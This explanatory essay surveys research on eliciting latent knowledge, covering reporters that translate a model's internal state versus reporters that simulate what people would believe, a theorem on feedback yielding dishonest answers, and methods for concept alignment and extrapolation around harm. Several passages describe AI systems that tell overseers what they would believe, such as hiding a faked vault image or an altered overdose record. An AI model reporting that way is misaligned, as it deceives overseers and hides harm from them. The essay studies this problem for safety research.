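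The standard example is a diamond in a vault. The developers add a reporter, which reads the internal state of the predicting model and answers questions in words. They train it on questions they can answer themselves. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. They give different answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" only if something fools the camera:

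| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | The diamond | Yes | No |

Suppose a hospital gives a patient an overdose and alters the records. A direct translator would report the injury, but a human simulator would say the patient was fine, because anyone who read the records would think so.

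The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Many suggested ways to detect the simulator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary, since the direct translator's answers differ between the two rows of the table and the simulator's don't. But a simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a random number to choose among the possibilities that a person couldn't rule out. Its answers would then vary without indicating where the diamond was.

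Sam Marks proposed a cleverer test. Imagine a thief who puts a fake picture in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the picture goes up between two frames of the video. Little has changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator's answers hardly change, but the simulator's answer jumps from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". Training could therefore penalize reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little. However, the predictor might store information as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is a small change that reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump instead.

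These counterexamples show that access to a model's internal state isn't a solution by itself. They don't show that the proposals would fail on real networks, because the Alignment Research Center was looking for methods that work even in the worst case. Even a direct translator might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?* describes plausible cases in which a plan contains all the information needed to locate the diamond, but some reasonable predictors would still answer "yes" wherever the diamond was.

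### Perfect feedback, dishonest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what feedback can achieve. The paper represents the AI's situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Most of the variables are facts about the world, but one is the AI's answer and another is the score it gets for that answer in training. The developers can base the score only on what they observe directly.

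In the main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report. They can't directly check an answer about sunshine, because nobody measures it, but the AI can still make a good guess because sunshine affects the measurements.

In this setting, an answer is honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable given what it has observed. Honest answers can still be false. For example, a soccer referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest but wrong when passing on one of their mistakes. Friedl and colleagues show that an AI's honest answers will always be true if its observations are enough to determine the answer and it is capable enough. One might therefore reward true answers in the hope of getting an honest AI.

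An evaluator has to decide which answers are true. Suppose the evaluator rewards answers that match their best guess, and makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict. Then every AI that does as well as possible in training will be dishonest, because it will repeat the evaluator's mistakes while believing something else.

The main theorem says that training may produce an AI that simulates the evaluator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares an AI whose goal is to say what is true with one whose goal is to say what the evaluator believes. While the evaluator is always right, both give the same answers and get the same score, so the score can't favor honesty. For example, suppose the evaluator judges sunshine by temperature alone, and every hot day in the training reports is sunny. If a later report describes a hot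 day with heavy rain, the honest AI says it probably wasn't sunny and the simulator says it was.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that simulators are likely. It assumes that the training method doesn't favor one AI over another when both do equally well on the training cases. Real training methods tend to favor simple solutions, so they might reliably produce honesty if honest reporting were simpler than simulating people. Nobody knows whether it is, though the Alignment Research Center often assumes in its counterexamples that simulating a person is simpler.

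The theorem also covers only feedback on behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback in future work. But researchers found the internal directions for moral concerns by using examples that people had sorted, so a direction for "harm" could equally be a direction for "what people call harm". To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases where they knew people were wrong about harm.

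Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that this leaves out the problem of different ontologies, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that doesn't correspond to anything in your world model. *core assumptions of elk* argues that the vault problem is solvable only if the diamond is a natural category for both the person and the predictor. It is reasonable to assume this about diamonds, but less safe to assume it about consent or a betrayal that nobody discovers.

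### When would a simulator be right?

Simulating people is plainly a mistake when the concept is diamonds or sunshine, but whether it is a mistake for harm depends on what harm is. The work on ELK doesn't draw on theories of color, but those theories imply different assessments of the two reporters.

If realism about harm is true, an AI that simulates people's judgments about harm is wrong wherever those judgments are wrong. Similarly, on Byrne and Hilbert's view, a machine that matched every survey about pure green could be mistaken about which shade is pure green, because the people surveyed could be mistaken.

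For a dispositionalist, simulating people is the right method, because harm depends on how they would respond. The vault's simulator goes wrong because it simulates people who have seen only the video. It would be right about harm if it simulated the correct observers under the correct conditions. Similarly, a machine that predicts which surfaces look alike to people must assume the correct lamp.

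A dispositionalist still needs a solution to ELK. In the overdose case, the AI must predict how people would respond if they knew what the hospital had done. To do that, it needs a simulator to predict their response and a direct translator to tell the simulated people about the overdose in terms they understand. Without the translator, the simulated people would be as badly informed as the real people who read the altered records.

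It also has to simulate the right people. In the drugged hospital, simulating the current patients would give the verdict that the lies are harmless. That verdict would be right on the plain reading of dispositionalism but wrong on the rigidified reading. On McDowell's view, no simulation could by itself determine whether the lies are harmful.

Projectivists also disagree with each other. If the error theory is true, the direct translator has no harm to report, so it should answer "no" to every question about harm, while the simulator would still answer as people do. A quasi-realist would say that neither reporter makes a moral judgment, because reporting disapproval isn't disapproving. So developers can't choose a reporter for questions about harm without taking a position on what harm is.

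### Alice and the unlocked buildings

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) is an early proposal for keeping an AI's concepts matched to people's while it learns what they value. It extends inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. The usual methods assume that people understand their situation as well as the AI does. If someone stands in a bike lane because they don't know what it is, an AI using them might infer that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

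Rane and colleagues imagine Alice, who is looking for coffee. She can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building that looks locked. She believes it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An AI that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The AI could instead infer her preferences and her understanding together. There are four possibilities, since she may prefer either place and may or may not know about the building. Suppose all four are equally likely at first, and she always goes to the place she prefers if she thinks she can reach it. Her trip to the restaurant rules out only the possibility that she prefers the bakery and knows about the building, so the AI should now be two-thirds confident that she prefers the restaurant. If the bakery is easy to reach on another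 day and she goes there, the only remaining possibility is that she prefers the bakery and didn't know about the building.

The method takes in people's actions, an accurate model of their surroundings and a list of ways they might misunderstand those surroundings. It produces a probability for each combination of values and understanding. Rane and colleagues tested it on mazes with shortcuts that some simulated walkers didn't know about. In the hardest scenario, a walker preferred a pink goal but could reach it without the shortcuts in only one of three mazes. A model that inferred only preferences wrongly assigned a high probability to the walker preferring the yellow goal. The method that inferred both preferences and understanding correctly identified the pink goal.

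So did 70% of the 100 people who took the same test. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% of them were right. The participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and at 0.76 with the other model's, but four scenarios are too few to support a strong conclusion from the difference.

The main weakness is that the researchers supplied the list of misunderstandings by hand, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. Alice's problem is also unusually simple, because she lacks a fact that the AI already has. The method may not help if the AI is the one missing a distinction. For example, if its model of a hospital leaves out whether surgeons tell the truth, and a patient walks out after discovering that a surgeon lied, every explanation on the AI's list will be wrong.

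### What did the rater think they saw?

People's ratings can mislead an AI in a similar way. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that an AI should treat such approval as a rating of what the people believed had happened. If they thought they saw a grasp, their approval is evidence that they value grasping.

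In the mathematical model, people judge events by their features. Each feature has a value, and the worth of an event is the sum of those values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. A rater applies the same values to the features they believe are present.

Suppose a rater values a cure at 10 and a lie to the patient at −4. The rater watches a video of a treatment, sees the cure but misses the lie, and scores the treatment 10. If raters miss every lie, the AI can't work out how much they mind lies, because any value fits their scores. But if a rater notices both the cure and the lie in another video and scores that treatment 6, the AI can infer that a lie is worth −4. It can then apply this value to the lies that raters missed, including the one in the first treatment, which was worth 6 by the rater's own values.

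The method infers the values behind people's ratings from the ratings themselves and a model of what the raters believed. In principle, it lets an AI learn about harm from people who often fail to notice it. Lang and Forré show that some ambiguity can remain, and that it disappears if the raters' beliefs cover enough combinations of features.

The hard part is knowing what the raters believed. We don't even have a list of the features people use. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different list could replace the human one. Roughly, it can if we can recover each human feature as a weighted sum of features on the new list, in a way that fits what people believe about what they observe. Their preliminary proposal is to build such a list from the internal states of large pretrained models.

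This translation could fail for consent, which requires the surgeon to perform the operation they described. Suppose the AI's list has one feature for whether the surgeon described an appendectomy and another for whether the surgeon performed one. No weighted sum of these features, even with a constant added, is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. The list needs a separate feature for the match. An AI could therefore have all the information about consent and still fail this test, because the translation isn't a weighted sum.

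### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong has worked on the different problem of what to do when the world changes and a concept no longer clearly applies. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. People used to define death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain went together. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. An AI police officer with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People now generally define death as brain death.

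Franklin and colleagues think that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features, which can stop occurring together in new situations. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to such a situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. AI systems often do this badly. For example, a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in medical images was really detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition.

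In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AI safety podcast interview, Armstrong describes a test with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". The AI then gets unlabeled pictures in which the faces and words don't always match. It should notice the change and produce two candidates for what its labels meant, one based on the expression and one on the text. The unlabeled pictures show which features can vary independently. Without them, there would be far too many candidates, since even one curve of a mouth might be enough to sort the training pictures.

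The method takes labeled old cases and unlabeled new ones and produces a list of candidate concepts. The hard part is choosing among them. Sometimes only one candidate is reasonable, as when someone paints a car a new color and it is obviously still a car. But Armstrong says that the everyday concept of temperature has two successors, the quantity that physicists measure and the way heat feels to us. The concept of red could also have two, a type of reflectance and a disposition to look a certain way.

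Armstrong suggests that an AI needn't always choose one candidate. It could look for outcomes that score reasonably well on every candidate, for instance by adding the logarithms of the scores. In the drugged hospital, honesty and contentment no longer go together. Suppose we score each from 1 to 10. With an ordinary sum, a hospital that gets 5 for both ties with one that gets 1 for honesty and 9 for contentment. Adding logarithms ranks the first hospital higher, so it is harder for the AI to make up for constant lies by keeping patients happy.

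Armstrong calls this kind of combination a placeholder and says it doesn't work when candidates are directly opposed. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that we can always invent opposed candidates. For example, someone who wants a high bank balance might want it only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and want a low balance after that. Armstrong replies that we should ignore such sudden reversals unless we have evidence for them, as scientists do. That is sensible for bank balances, but in the drugged hospital patients do stop objecting to lies, and someone still has to decide whether this is evidence about harm or an effect of the drug.

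The concept of a person may be harder to extend. Armstrong thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is relatively clear, and that they would have been more complicated if many Neanderthals were still alive. Copied minds and AI systems could make it less clear who counts as a person. Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that theory can't show in advance whether concept extrapolation will succeed, so researchers need to try it and see.

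### Should an AI use human concepts at all?

Young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. Rane and colleagues, in *Concept Alignment*, point out that a child and an adult may therefore find it hard to agree on fair shares. They think AI systems should understand the world through human concepts, so that people can predict and correct what the systems do. They blame a fatal self-driving car accident on the car's lack of a concept of someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. But they accept that unfamiliar ways of thinking can be valuable for discovery. The Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players with a move that, according to the player, no human would have made.

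Rane and colleagues want talking to an AI to be functionally equivalent to talking to a person. A human simulator might achieve that without meaning what we mean by "harm". They seem aware of this danger, since they also say that a shared conceptual structure matters more than how well an AI uses language. But conversation alone won't show whether an AI shares that structure, so we need another way to check.

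The juice example can also support the other side. The adult has the better concept, and an AI that had to think about juice as the child does would pour unequal shares. Similarly, we wouldn't want a medical AI to keep the old concept of death. The work on ELK doesn't require an AI to think in human terms. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. If someone finds a reliable map, the AI can use whatever concepts give the best predictions.

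One compromise is to let the AI predict in its own terms but state its goals in ours. This works well for dividing juice between children, where the concept of volume tells us how much each child gets but not whether equal shares are fair. It works less well when the AI proposes a change to the goal itself, such as a new concept of harm that leaves out undiscovered betrayals because they don't help it predict anything. A child who doubts an adult's claim that the shares are equal can pour the juice back into matching glasses and compare. If the AI claims that a chemical is harmful, people can look for the injuries the AI predicts. No similar test would show that undiscovered betrayals are harmless, and better predictions aren't a reason to stop caring about them.
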